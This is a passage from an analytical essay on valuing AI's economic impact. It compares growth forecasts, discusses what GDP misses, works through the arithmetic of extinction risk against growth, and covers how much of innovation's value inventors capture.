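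The ten-year gap depends mostly on the highest growth forecast. With a top growth rate of 18 percent, the highest among Korinek's scenarios that Shenk cites, the gap falls to about $390 trillion. Discounting the original sum at 4 percent would reduce it only to about $760 trillion.

The 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI and refers to the whole world. According to a note under the chart on AI Frontiers, which published the article, the chart applies every growth rate, including the consultancy McKinsey's estimate for 47 countries, to American GDP. Where a forecast gives only the extra growth from AI, the chart adds it to a baseline of 2 percent. This puts the forecasts on a common scale, but it gives the United States a growth rate that nobody forecast for it specifically.

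Some of the comparisons in the text also mix units. Shenk describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and Korinek, which is Korinek's 18 percent growth in one year divided by Acemoglu's 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years. Acemoglu's gain is about 0.07 percent a year, so the difference in annual rates is about 250-fold.

The quadrillion measures how far apart the forecasters are, not AI's value, because both paths include AI. Shenk traces the disagreement to whether AI can do hard-to-check work such as diagnosis and teaching, whether regulation and habit will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. He suggests watching wages in different occupations, adoption in regulated industries such as health care, and patents per dollar of research. These would give earlier evidence about the causes of growth than GDP could.

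*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), also from RAND, does compare two explicit paths. In one, AI agents work autonomously and can copy themselves, while in the other, AI remains a set of tools that help people. Across many simulations covering 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ends up 3.6 times as large.

A few extreme simulations pull up both numbers. An extra 3.8 percentage points of growth a year would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median difference of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma puts the cost of giving up autonomous AI at 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, or $37 trillion to $86 trillion at mid-2025 output. This covers only the value of autonomy, because the comparison path already includes useful AI tools. The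 estimate also assumes that developers solve the safety problems, so Sytsma presents it as how large the gain in safety or stability would need to be to justify giving up autonomous AI.

### What output leaves out

All these estimates except Clancy's treat a dollar of output as a dollar of benefit. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* defines GDP as the market value of what labour and property in a country produce. If a free online encyclopedia replaces a printed one, GDP falls by the price of the books and rises only by whatever the website spends, even though readers have more to read.

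Falling prices cause a similar problem. The newsletter Import AI describes research by economists who found that spending on AI grows only moderately because the price of a given level of ability falls almost as fast as use rises. If people use ten times as much AI at a tenth of the price, spending does not change. As with computers, real GDP reflects the gain only if statisticians measure the fall in price correctly. The benefit to buyers may also be worth far more than the price they pay, a gap that historians try to measure with social savings.

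Health is the largest omission in Clancy's example, accounting for almost 40 percent of the total value. A cheap pill that replaces an expensive operation can even lower GDP at first, because the country spends less on treatment.

GDP also leaves out leisure. If AI let everyone produce the same output in 10 percent fewer hours, output per person would not change. Wages and other labour income make up about 60 percent of American output, so at average pay the free time would be worth about 6 percent of GDP, or $1.8 trillion a year. But that value applies to time people choose to take off, and someone who loses a job to AI also works fewer hours but may be much worse off.

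GDP can overstate a gain too, because it includes production that only replaces worn-out equipment. FRED's *Net national product*, which subtracts that wear and tear, was $26.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, about a sixth below GDP. The difference matters for AI because its chips become obsolete within a few years. If an economy produces $100 billion more but has to spend $40 billion of it replacing old chips, it is only $60 billion better off.

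An average doesn't show who gets the money. A 1 percent rise in American output could mean $900 for every person, or $90,000 for each of the richest 3.4 million people and nothing for anyone else. The formula gives both the same value. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and under that assumption the equal split does far more good.

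Output is least useful as a measure of value when there is a risk of catastrophe. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports a calculation by Stanford economist Chad Jones that growth of 10 percent a year would raise incomes more than 50-fold in 40 years. That figure assumes continuous compounding, and annual compounding gives 45-fold. Growth of 2 percent a year would raise incomes 2.2-fold over the same period.

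Suppose the faster path carries a probability p of human extinction. Someone who cared only about expected output in year 40 would prefer it whenever 45 × (1 − p) exceeds 2.2, so they would accept up to about a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. Hardly anyone would take that risk, because people value their lives for more than what they produce, and an income 45 times as large does not make life 45 times as good.

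By the same arithmetic, a tiny risk can outweigh a small economic gain. With r at 4 percent and g at 2, all future American output is worth about $1,530 trillion. A one-year pause that costs $300 billion, as in the earlier example, pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, even if we place no value on the lives themselves. Anyone arguing for or against a pause therefore needs to estimate the risk as well as growth.

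### Social value and what inventors earn

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use the growth trend to value research spending. (This is Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report.) Suppose that research costs a share c of output each year and produces all growth in output per person. One year of research then raises output permanently by g, and the ratio of benefits to costs is

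benefit / cost = g / (r × c)

With g at 1.8 percent, r at 5 percent and c at 2.7 percent, each dollar of research returns about $13. New ideas often need new equipment before they raise output, and including that investment raises c to 6.7 percent of output. A summary on the blog Marginal Revolution then gives the ratio of benefits to costs as 5.3, equivalent to a return of 27 percent a year. Including the value of better health, or benefits to other countries, would raise the ratio.

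The most important assumption is again the counterfactual, which here is that output per person would not grow at all without research. If research were responsible for only half of growth, the ratio of 5.3 would fall to about 2.7, which is still a good return.

Innovators receive little of this value. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises a study by William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The figure covers only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices.

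Innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the product. For a permanent gain, their share of the present value is

inventors' share = first-year share × (r − g) / (r − g + d)

where d is the yearly rate at which the profits shrink. With r − g at about 9 percent, this reproduces the 2.2 percent. With r − g at 2 percent, as in the $15.3 trillion example, the share is only 0.6 percent, or about $100 billion. A low discount rate raises the value to society much more than the value to inventors, whose profits come early and do not last.

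The share of the benefits that innovators keep varies between industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of what their products are worth, while better weather forecasts mostly benefit the people who use them. Nordhaus also applied his estimate to the technology boom of the late 1990s. If innovators had been able to keep 90 percent of the benefits, faster productivity growth in computing and related industries could have justified a $6 trillion rise in the value of their stock, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With his estimate of what they really kept, it justified only $400 billion, so investors may have been right about the technology but overestimated how much of the benefit innovators would keep.

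The same gap applies to Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, which he describes as an incentive to develop AI. If developers kept 2.2 percent of it, they would receive about $300 trillion, which is still an enormous incentive. But that percentage is an average for American business up to 2001 and may not apply to AI. A few companies with the best models and chips could keep more, while cheap open models could push the share lower.

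Profits can also overstate social value. A company that wins $10 billion of business from rivals with a slightly better product earns far more than it adds in value to society, because the rivals would have served customers almost as well. Jones and Summers work from growth in the whole economy, where one company's gain at another's expense cancels out, so they don't have to add up such transfers firm by firm.
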